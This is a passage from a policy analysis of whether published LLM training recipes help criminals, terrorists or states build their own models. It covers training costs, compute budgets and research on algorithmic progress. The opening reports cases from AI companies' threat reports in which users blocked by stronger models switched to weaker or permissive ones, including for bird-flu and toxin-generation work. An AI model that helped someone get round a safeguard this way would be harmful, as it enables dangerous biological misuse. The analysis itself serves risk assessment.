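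Another researcher, who was working on bird flu, used two of Anthropic's weaker models because the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic estimated that this greatly limited the help the researcher received. In both cases, people who met a barrier moved to the next-best model they could reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly reports that people who misuse AI more generally may use different models at different points in their work. As long as a permissive model is available, switching to it is far easier than training a replacement.

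Premise 1 is less secure for specialised scientific models. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to help build a system that generated and optimised toxin molecules. The stated aim was to develop medicines, but the system could also have produced harmful compounds. Anthropic calls it a "generative pipeline" and doesn't say whether the researcher trained a model for it or assembled existing ones. Either way, the researcher needed something other than a general-purpose chatbot. A similar project might well use published training methods without pre-training a large language model.

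The evidence is also poor for the groups that matter most to the wider argument. The kinds of actor Anthropic lists in its report include state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propagandists and politically motivated individuals, but not terrorists, so we can learn very little from its cases about what terrorists would do. A state that trained a model on its own machines would have no reason to involve an American AI company, unless it wanted to distil that company's model. The spies in these reports used Claude and Gemini, but a government could give its hackers access to commercial models while a separate agency trained one in secret. The companies' threat reports would reveal the hackers' use of commercial models but probably miss the secret training.

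## Could a criminal or terrorist group afford to use a pre-training recipe?

Premise 2 is that malicious actors lack the compute and staff to act on a recipe. For pre-training, this is true of most of them, but the richest could afford more than the critics suppose. The final training run, which produces the released model, can cost as little as a few million dollars, though the experiments, chips and salaries behind it cost far more.

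### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the cost of the final training run, assuming that an Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
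| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek's pre-training used 2,048 chips for a little under two months. The company notes that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs to test architectures, algorithms and data.

The reported chip-hours are plausible, though some people doubted these numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's size and data that the run needed about 2.5 million chip-hours. Its dollar estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. DeepSeek seems to have been unusually efficient. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips and performed no better.

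The company's total spending was much higher. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. They believed that the company had access to around 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that set up DeepSeek. In their view, the $6 million quoted as the cost of V3 is only one item in the model's full cost.

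A group that had the recipe would pay neither sum. It could rent chips for two months, and it wouldn't need servers for trading, customers or other models. It would also avoid some of the research, because DeepSeek has published the equations for one of V3's main innovations, a way of compressing what the model stores about a conversation. According to Patel and colleagues, that innovation took a team several months to develop. But the run costs $5.6 million only if the team gets it right the first time.

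### Experiments and salaries

Other companies' spending suggests how much experimentation accompanies a final run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent, based on spending they disclosed when they went public. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. At those ratios, a final run costing $5.6 million would imply total spending on research compute of between $25 million and $58 million.

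A follower that already knows what works should need fewer experiments, so its final runs should take a larger share. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, so it's unclear how much of the $25 million to $58 million a published recipe would save.

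Research staff can cost nearly as much as hardware. Huxiu's *一边烧钱，一边降价，大模型靠什么赚钱？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites Epoch AI's estimates of the development costs of four large models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Hardware accounted for 47 to 67 per cent of the cost, research staff 29 to 49 per cent, and energy 2 to 6 per cent.

Frontier AI labs now spend far more than any criminal group could. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But smaller companies can still train large models. Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained Trinity Large, a model with about 400 billion parameters, on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips over 33 days. VentureBeat reports that the company had 30 employees and had raised just under $50 million, and that it spent $20 million of that on this run.

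That $20 million probably covers more than the final run. If it covered only that run, the price would be about $12 per chip-hour, six times what DeepSeek assumed, for a chip that VentureBeat describes as twice as fast as the previous generation. Data Phoenix, an AI newsletter, says the $20 million covered six months' work, which seems more likely.

Post-training has also become much more expensive for some developers. *Xiaomi's AI models training cost over HK$240,000 per hour*, published in The Standard, reported in September that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, was spending up to $31,000 an hour to train two new models. Huxiu says this was for reinforcement learning alone. At that rate, $1 million would last about 32 hours. DeepSeek's $10,000 for the same stage is tiny by comparison, although it excludes the cost of the separate reasoning model from which V3 learned.

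### What criminals and states can spend

A few criminals could easily afford a run like V3's. In 2024, the US Justice Department alleged that LockBit, a ransomware group, had extorted at least $500 million from its victims and that its leader had received at least $100 million of it. V3's final run would have cost about 1 per cent of the $500 million. The FBI held North Korea responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in a single day in February 2025, which is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of the cost of all DeepSeek's servers.

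These are extreme cases. RAND's scale assigns major criminal groups and well-resourced terrorist organisations a budget of $1 million for one break-in, which is less than a fifth of what V3's final run cost. Criminals also can't spend everything they take in. LockBit split its ransoms with the affiliates who carried out the attacks, and thieves have to launder stolen cryptocurrency before they can safely spend it.

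Lack of money rules out individuals, small gangs and probably most terrorist groups, but not the largest ransomware groups, and certainly not states.

### Chips, staff and secrecy

Money alone may not be enough to get the chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has said, "Money has never been the problem for us," and that the problem was American bans on shipments of advanced chips. North Korea is under much stricter sanctions than any Chinese company. A criminal group could try to rent chips, but it would have to hide its identity and purpose from a cloud provider for two months while using about 2,000 of them. A few providers probably own a large fraction of all AI compute, and they could check their customers much more thoroughly than they do now.

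A group could attract less attention by using fewer chips, but training would take longer. Pre-training V3 on 256 chips instead of 2,048 would take more than 14 months. By then, somebody would probably have released a better model for free.

A criminal or terrorist group would also struggle to hire skilled staff. DeepSeek had about 150 employees when Patel and colleagues wrote, and it allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. A ransomware group might match the pay, but its recruits would risk prison for work they could do legally elsewhere. Each extra engineer could also inform on the others. States, by contrast, can assign scientists to a secret project and protect them from prosecution. AI agents may eventually do some of the work that would otherwise require skilled staff, especially in post-training.

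### Unwritten know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training recipe can exist as code, internal documents and knowledge in its developers' heads. Publication can share the code and documents at most, so even a detailed published recipe is incomplete.

A competent engineer could implement some of V3's methods from their written descriptions. For example, DeepSeek needed to stop its router from sending too many tokens to a few popular experts, and the usual remedy can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small adjustable bonus in the router's choice. After each training step, the system lowers the bonus of any overloaded expert and raises that of any underused one. The software that keeps 2,048 chips exchanging data without long waits would be much harder to reproduce, even though DeepSeek explains how it works.

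The report is also of limited help to a team whose run is going wrong. V3's training went so smoothly that DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier version of the model. A less experienced team might see the model's error suddenly jump after three weeks and have to decide whether to wait, change a setting or go back to a saved copy.

Poor engineering raises the bill even when nothing breaks. Denain and Wu convert training compute into dollars with this formula:

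cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that the run achieves, and they assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At their figure for the H800's speed and a price of $2 an hour per chip, a run of that size costs $5.3 million at 35 per cent utilisation and $12.3 million at 15 per cent. A team that uses its chips less efficiently could therefore pay more than twice as much for the same model.

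Arcee is the best evidence that newcomers can overcome a lack of unwritten know-how. Its business had been adapting other companies' models, and Interconnects, a newsletter about language models, quotes it as saying it had little pre-training experience when it began the run. But Arcee could hire openly, deal with suppliers under its own name and ask outsiders for advice. Fuller publication also makes unwritten know-how less of an obstacle. The K2 Team and Ai2 released working code and described some of their failures, so a newcomer has less to work out alone than with the V3 report.

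### How falling costs spread a capability

The cost of reaching any given level of performance keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of who benefits. Money buys operations, and operations buy performance:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, fₕ gives the number of operations it buys, and fₐ gives the performance p that those operations produce. Cheaper chips improve fₕ and better training methods improve fₐ. Together they can cut costs quickly. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

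Such improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so actors who could already reach that level can now exceed it.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors and an unspecified "Capability X", which appears once a model is good enough. The large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. The secondary actor, perhaps a small AI company, has a moderate budget. The third is an individual or a small research project with very little money. At first none of them can train a model with Capability X. The large investor can do so after one round of improvements, the secondary actor after two, and the individual after three. By then the large investor has a far better model.

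They give no dates or prices, so suppose that Capability X first costs $100 million and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. The secondary actor, with $10 million, can afford it after about two years, and the individual, with $100,000, after a little over six.

The basic model assumes that everyone learns of each improvement at once, but Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret. Outsiders then have to wait for a leak or discover the methods independently. Secrecy therefore delays the access effect, and publishing a method shortens that delay. The delay is useful if governments and companies use it to prepare defences.

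A company has to compete with better models, so it needs to stay near the frontier. A criminal may need only a model that is good enough for a particular fraud or attack, however much better other models are, in which case the access effect is the one of the two effects that matters. A defender with a stronger model may be able to compensate, for example by finding software flaws first, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in biology. They also note that some dangerous capabilities could appear first in specialised biological models, which need far less compute.

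Another assumption in their basic model, that actors can use only the models they train themselves, is plainly false today. When a large investor releases its model's weights, the individual gets Capability X immediately without paying for training.

### When training beats downloading

A malicious group with a secret recipe therefore has to ask whether it could train something better than it can download. Let C be the cost of the open model's final run, B the group's budget, and m the recipe's efficiency multiplier, meaning how many times less compute it needs than the open model's methods for the same performance. Spending B with the secret recipe is then as good as spending m × B with the open model's methods. If everyone pays the same price for compute, training beats downloading only when

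m × B > C, or m > C/B

Against DeepSeek-V3, a group with $1 million needs a multiplier above 5.6 and a person with $10,000 needs one of about 560.

Free models have improved since then. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* describes two open-weight models that DeepSeek released in 2026. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule its pre-training took about three times as many operations as V3's. At V3's cost per operation, pre-training would have cost roughly $16 million for V4-Pro and about $4 million for the smaller V4-Flash.

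| Free model to beat | Estimated final run | Multiplier needed with $10,000 | With $1 million | With $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | 560 | 5.6 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $4 million | 400 | 4 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $16 million | 1,600 | 16 | 0.16 |

A multiplier of 16 would be a very valuable secret. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods reduced the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, so 16 equals roughly two and a half years of progress by the whole field. The person with $10,000 would need nearly seven years' worth. Each multiplier is also relative to the methods used to train the model in that row. A recipe 5.6 times as efficient as V3's might be no better than the one DeepSeek used for V4. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, also reports that by September Xiaomi's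 MiMo-V2.6-Pro had replaced V4-Pro as the highest-scoring open-weight model.

For a group with $100 million, the required multiplier is below 1, so it could match V4-Pro without any secret if it could reproduce DeepSeek's methods. A better recipe would let it surpass V4-Pro. The critics' argument therefore fails for a state, or for a criminal as rich as prosecutors say LockBit's leader is, if either wants a private model better than any free one. They would still have to want that model enough to spend the money and risk discovery.

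The omissions from this sum make training even less attractive for most groups. The sum excludes experiments, salaries, data and failed runs, and it assumes that the group pays as little per operation as DeepSeek did. Newcomers may pay far more. Trinity Large took less than half as many operations as V3, yet Arcee reportedly spent $20 million. If a group pays twice DeepSeek's price, the multiplier it needs doubles. Some improvements in method also save much less on small runs than on large ones, so a recipe that saves a rival lab a lot of money might do little for a group with $1 million. The group could also spend its budget on fine-tuning the free model instead, so a model it trained from scratch would have to beat the fine-tuned version.

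The calculation treats performance as a single quantity, which biases it in the opposite direction. It misses cases where a small, specialised model would be worth training because every free model is poor at the attacker's task.

### If companies stopped releasing strong models

In its review of 2025, Epoch AI expected that any frontier capability would probably be widely available and unrestricted within a year. This forecast depends on companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to make. Huxiu reports that MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development in the first half of 2026. A company spending that much might eventually keep its best weights private, or a government might forbid their release.

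If every developer stopped, V4-Pro would slowly become easier to beat, at a rate that would depend partly on whether developers kept publishing their methods. Suppose that methods keep improving threefold a year and that a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, roughly the past trend Pilz and colleagues cite for AI chips. If everyone can read about the new methods, a group with $1 million can match V4-Pro after about two years, and a person with $10,000 after about five. If developers keep every new method secret and nobody else discovers them, only cheaper chips help, and the group needs about eight years and the individual about 21.

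These numbers are extrapolated a long way from two trends, and they overstate what secrecy could achieve, because employees change jobs and researchers rediscover each other's ideas. They still show that secrecy about pre-training methods could delay malicious actors by years if no new open models were released, though at present it delays them very little.

Even then, most malicious users would probably not start training. They could still buy or steal access to closed models, which would be much better than anything they could make for $1 million. Some groups would try to steal weights. Pre-training would appeal mainly to groups that had millions of dollars to spend and couldn't let a provider see their work, which again means states and a few very rich criminals.

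Open-weight releases are also unlikely to stop completely, because one determined developer could continue them. The Decoder describes Chinese companies as the dominant producers of open-weight models, but Meta, Arcee and publicly funded institutes release them too. Developers might more plausibly keep releasing general models while holding back those with dangerous skills. Free models would then become outdated only in the areas where misuse is most serious, and recipes for those skills would gain value first.

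A developer can stop releasing weights at any time, but it can't withdraw a recipe that people have already copied. If it thinks strong open models may disappear, it has some reason to be careful now about publishing methods that will still be useful in several years.

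## Who gains from published architectures and scaling results?

A single efficiency multiplier for each recipe is a simplification, because the same architecture might halve the cost of a small model and make a large one ten times cheaper. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, allow for this by making the multiplier a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs only

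C / f(C)

If a published method halves the compute needed for training at every scale, all developers save the same share of their compute. If the reduction grows with scale, the developer with the largest training run saves the largest share.

### Small refinements and two large changes

Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made pre-training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They took a small modern model, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, such as a different optimiser or another way of encoding each word's position in the text, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

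Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the best designs from before 2017, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. The changes evidently overlap, so a developer who adds a published refinement to a modern model will probably gain less than the published figure.

The 7.9 includes the switch to the transformer, which looks modest at this size. Before it, leading language models used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries what it has read forward in a summary of fixed size. A transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the curve

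L − 1.9 = A / C^α

where L is the error on held-out text, A is a constant and 1.9 is the part of the error that they expect no model to remove. The exponent α, which determines how quickly extra compute reduces the rest, was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage.

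The other large change concerns how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. By their rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model about 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind concluded that model size and data should grow equally, about tenfold each, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Later work traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. Gundlach and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the Chinchilla rule is right and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older one.

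They then extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted 2.6-fold, which multiply to about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose gains depend on the amount of compute, make up 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be only about 20-fold.

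The 3,360 figure is extrapolated from small experiments. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the curves run about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and that the pattern could change at larger scales. If the gap between the curves' exponents were 25 per cent larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves pinned to a measured result. The two scale-dependent changes still provided most of the gain in every version of the calculation, so I trust the ranking much more than the 3,360.

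Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test mixture-of-experts designs, such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and K2-Horizon, and may also have underestimated their benefit. They credit these designs with a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two other papers that found larger gains, one of 7-fold at 10²² operations and the other of 20-fold at 10²⁰. In both papers, the gain grows with compute.

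### What counts as a small budget

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have benefited more from better algorithms than small ones. That seems right, but "small" here includes runs far below what an individual could afford. At DeepSeek-V3's price for pre-training, a dollar buys about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, so a run of 10¹⁶ operations would cost less than two cents and one of 1.3 × 10²² about $21,000. Most of the growth from a 20-fold gain to a 3,360-fold one therefore occurs at scales a single hacker with $10,000 could afford.

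The Chinchilla correction shows how one published finding can be worth different amounts to different readers. It takes a sentence to explain and costs nothing to adopt. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for the gain, and putting DeepSeek's price into it produces these figures:

| Training budget | Operations it buys | Gain from the Chinchilla correction |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 |
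| $10,000 | 6 × 10²¹ | 3 |
| $1 million | 6 × 10²³ | 14 |
| $100 million | 6 × 10²⁵ | About 100 |

The last row is unrealistic, because anyone spending $100 million would surely have noticed that the older rule was failing. In the other rows, the person with $10,000 gains less than the group with $1 million, but a threefold saving is still worth having. The transformer's advantage also grows with budget, by about 13-fold between $10,000 and $100 million, but it is already very large at $10,000.

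Scale-dependence alone doesn't make a published architecture useless to people with little money, but the developers of free models can read the same publication. A malicious group that wants to beat a free model needs a better method than the model's developer used. Once a method is public, the next free model will probably include it, and if the gain grows with compute, the developer's larger training run will benefit more than the group's. Publishing a scale-dependent architecture therefore makes it harder for a small group to train a better model than it can download.

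Savings are also only part of an architecture's value. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han took one openly published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. Six years of changes to the models, from GPT-2 to Ai2's OLMo 2, made training 3.7 times as efficient, compared with 12 times for changes to the data.

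Dwarkesh Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models mattered less. They think it mainly made larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out, and chips spend too long waiting for each other. Many published innovations fix these problems and save nothing on a small run that doesn't have them. A technique that keeps thousands of chips working together is no use to someone with eight, so this is good support for the critics.

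### Who could have found it anyway

Uplift depends on both the size of the gain and whether the reader would have discovered the method alone. The richest labs may therefore benefit less than their savings suggest. Forethought argues that methods whose value grows with compute become easier to discover as training runs get larger. If nobody had invented the transformer by now, even a very poor first attempt at one would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale, and a lab that regularly trains huge models would probably notice.

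A smaller developer might test the same idea on a small model, see little or no improvement, and give up. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method could even make small models worse while improving large ones. This developer can learn from the published results of a large run what it couldn't have learned from its own experiments.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the Goldilocks zone for a large-scale architecture contains organisations that can pay for one big training run but not for a series of failed ones. That description fits second-tier labs and some governments much better than the leading American companies, and it hardly fits criminal gangs.

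### How much comes from compute alone

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, approached the question from the other end. Instead of testing individual methods, they collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and asked why some scored better than others on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted the equation

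score = β₀ + β log C + period + developer + remainder

with the score expressed as log-odds. The period term captures progress that the whole field shares. The developer term captures whatever makes one company consistently more efficient than another, which could be a secret method, better data or simply better engineers. The remainder is peculiar to each model.

Compute explained between 80 and 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start of the period, and GPT-4.5, the top model at the end. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute, however good its methods.

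Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Small developers would have needed about 61 times as much compute to match Nvidia, the most efficient developer, and nearly as much to match Microsoft. The least compute a major developer used to reach a score of 15 per cent, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues note that cheaper models of this kind could also increase misuse, though not necessarily of the most advanced technology.

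Part of this efficiency comes from other models' compute. The 50-fold fall ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling the original into the smaller model. The compute figure for Minitron appears to cover only the distillation. Mertens and colleagues say they count the use of a "teacher" model as part of a company's secret sauce. Someone who read a full account of Minitron's training would still need a larger model to start from, though they could now download one.

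Mertens and colleagues also relied on outside estimates of the size of 16 models, because companies such as OpenAI don't disclose it. The main results held when they left those models out. They excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so their results may describe today's best systems less well.

### Do the two papers conflict?

Gundlach and colleagues find that better methods help most at large scale, which seems to conflict with Mertens and colleagues' finding that methods matter most for small models.

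Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the papers compare. Gundlach and colleagues measure modern designs against a technology that the field abandoned years ago. Every model in the other paper's dataset came out after the transformer, so that dataset doesn't capture the largest gain Gundlach and colleagues found. The second paper also includes improvements from data, distillation and post-training, which the first paper's experiments left out. These improvements are especially useful for small models.

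The equation that Mertens and colleagues use also treats each period's shared progress as a fixed multiplier at every scale. If a new method works better on large runs, the equation will credit some of its benefit to compute. Their own results contain a hint of this. They convert a period's effect, δ, into a compute multiplier, M, with

M = 10^(δ/β)

For all 809 models, δ is 0.692 and β is 0.789, which gives shared progress of 7.5-fold. They also ran the analysis separately for the larger and smaller halves of the major developers' models. The same formula gives about 51-fold for the larger half and less than 2-fold for the smaller half. With only 61 models in each half, these estimates are very imprecise, and the estimate for the smaller half is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Still, the difference is in the direction Gundlach and colleagues would expect.

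Gundlach and colleagues argue that the measured gain from an architecture depends on the baseline. A modern mixture-of-experts model's efficiency advantage over an LSTM appears to grow by 63 per cent a year, but only because each year's models are larger. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A claim that a published architecture is worth "a factor of 100" is therefore meaningless unless we know what the reader would otherwise have used, and by now almost every reader would have used a transformer.

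### The dispute over catching up

Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar ones, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly three- to fourfold a year. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues implies a gain of about 2.1-fold a year. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, proposed a far higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

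MIRI's number measures something different. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Catch-up progress is the relevant measure for a malicious group that wants a capability others already have.

For each level on an index of benchmark scores, MIRI's researcher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to measure how fast the compute needed fell. Averaging the slopes with subjective weights gave a reduction of almost 60-fold a year, while the median was 16-fold. Overall, the researcher estimated a 20-fold reduction a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2-fold and 200-fold.

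The individual slopes ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, a spread that casts doubt on the estimate. One commenter argued that wasteful models such as xAI's Grok 3 had inflated the result, since almost any successor would look efficient beside them. When the researcher removed Grok 3 and one other model, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The commenter still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, but agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate for catch-up.

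Epoch AI's researchers have been more cautious. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models that had taken different tests on a common scale and found faster progress than earlier work had, though broadly consistent with it. According to MIRI, they also tried the line-drawing method, got a median of about 10-fold a year, and put the result in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. MIRI replies that the Epoch AI researchers' preferred method depended on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama family. Epoch AI has since given a best guess of 10-fold a year in its newsletter, with a range from 2 to 50, so the two sides are now much closer than their headlines suggest.

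If catch-up is this fast, secrecy about pre-training delays others for less time than a threefold rate would suggest. Matching DeepSeek V4-Pro with $1 million requires a 16-fold improvement, which would take a little over a year at Epoch AI's rate and just under a year at MIRI's. Someone with $10,000 would have to wait about three years or two and a half, respectively. In discussing biological weapons, Epoch AI raises the concern that novices might be able to train a dangerous model themselves shortly after the leading labs do.

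But none of these rates shows how much of the progress comes from publication. Followers also catch up through distillation, synthetic data written by stronger models, and the encouragement of knowing that something is possible. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its compute. A company that published nothing about its methods would still help its followers in all of these ways by selling access to its model.

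Whether followers ever fully catch up also depends on what we measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leading developer, whose spending grows every year, with one on a fixed budget. Cheaper chips and better methods make effective compute grow exponentially for both, but the leader's grows faster. If performance has a ceiling, like a test with a top score of 100 per cent, the two eventually converge because neither can exceed it. If it has no ceiling, the gap lasts for ever unless performance grows extremely slowly with effective compute C, more slowly than log log C.

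They illustrate this with two software engineers. One gives a coding model short tasks and checks the results, so a cheap model will eventually be almost as useful to that engineer as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and will always prefer the leading lab's model. Many fraudsters are probably like the first engineer, but a group racing defenders to find software flaws may always want the strongest model.

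Mathematically, if performance has a ceiling, a poorer developer will converge with a richer one as long as its effective compute keeps growing exponentially. Cheaper chips alone could sustain that growth, so withholding methods would slow the poorer developer down, perhaps by many years, but wouldn't stop it from reaching the ceiling.

### Who copied DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful case for seeing who uses a published architecture, which averages over hundreds of models don't show. DeepSeek described the architecture in detail in December 2024, and several developers then built large models with similar designs. The main features of DeepSeek's design are many small experts and a form of attention that compresses what the model stores about a conversation.

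| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Connection with DeepSeek's design | Developer's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | Same compressed attention and similar layout, with more experts | Moonshot AI raised over $1 billion in a 2024 funding round |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra, November 2025 | 702 billion (36 billion) | Same compressed attention, with a mixture of experts | Sber, Russia's largest bank, earns over 1.5 trillion roubles a year |
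| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion) | Close enough to run on software written for DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral AI, a French company, raised €1.7 billion in 2025 |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | Compressed attention, plus a later DeepSeek technique for long documents | Z.ai raised over $500 million when it went public in 2026 |

All four developers had hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but their training runs cost less than that. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly $5 million at DeepSeek's price. Training GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens would have cost about $11 million. Mistral used 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. As with DeepSeek, most of the money paid for the staff, hardware and experiments around the final run.

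This is strong evidence for premise 4, that rival labs can act on a recipe. It is weaker evidence that nobody else can, because a group that trained a model in secret wouldn't announce which architecture it had used. Rival labs also aren't all ordinary businesses, since the Russian state owns a majority of Sber.

Moonshot's technical report shows how a well-resourced lab uses a published design. The company said that K2 followed a similar architecture to DeepSeek-V3, but it ran its own scaling experiments before settling the details. These suggested that adding experts would improve the model even if the number active at a time stayed the same, so Moonshot used 384 where DeepSeek had used 256. It also halved the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier text, because the extra heads improved the model only slightly and required much more computation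 on long documents. DeepSeek's publication gave Moonshot a starting point already proven at full scale, but Moonshot still needed its own resources to improve on it.

We can't tell how much worse these models would have been without DeepSeek's report. Their developers employed capable researchers who might have found something equally good. They also had a practical reason to copy DeepSeek-V3, because many companies already had software for running it, and a model with the same layout could use that software almost immediately.

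Some of what they copied had little effect on the cost of training. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain in training efficiency at large scale, but reports no gain from multi-query attention. Multi-query attention reduces what a model has to store, and DeepSeek's later compressed attention serves a similar purpose. The savings come when the finished model answers questions, so they are worth most to a company with millions of customers. A criminal who wants them can download a model that already has them.

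Released weights reveal a model's basic architecture, so keeping it secret is an option mainly for companies that keep their weights private. Companies that release weights can still choose whether to explain the design and report how they tested it. Doing so saves competitors some trial and error but reveals much less than the weights already have.

### Hyperparameters

Hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size, are the easiest part of a recipe to copy, because doing so only requires entering the numbers. To find good learning rates, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight at each of 11 model sizes for every design they tested, which took 88 short training runs per design before the main experiment.

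Publication removes some of the work of tuning a recipe. When Dwarkesh Patel and Han compared recipes from different years, they had to search for good learning rates for every recipe except OLMo 2, for which Ai2 had published the best settings for small models along with the recipe.

EleutherAI, a research collective with little money, also based its hyperparameters for GPT-NeoX-20B, released in 2022, on those OpenAI had published for GPT-3. It couldn't afford a proper search for a model with 20 billion parameters. A rough estimate from 2022 suggests that using the published settings shortened the project by about two weeks. By the same estimate, having a full set of hyperparameters saves about 8 per cent (plausibly 1 to 20 per cent) of the compute needed to replicate a model like GPT-3, or about $440,000 for GPT-3 itself.

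These are one person's guesses, but the order of magnitude is believable. A saving of that size helps a small lab stretch its budget. It wouldn't make a large training run affordable for a group that couldn't otherwise pay for it, since the group would still have to pay the other 80 to 99 per cent.

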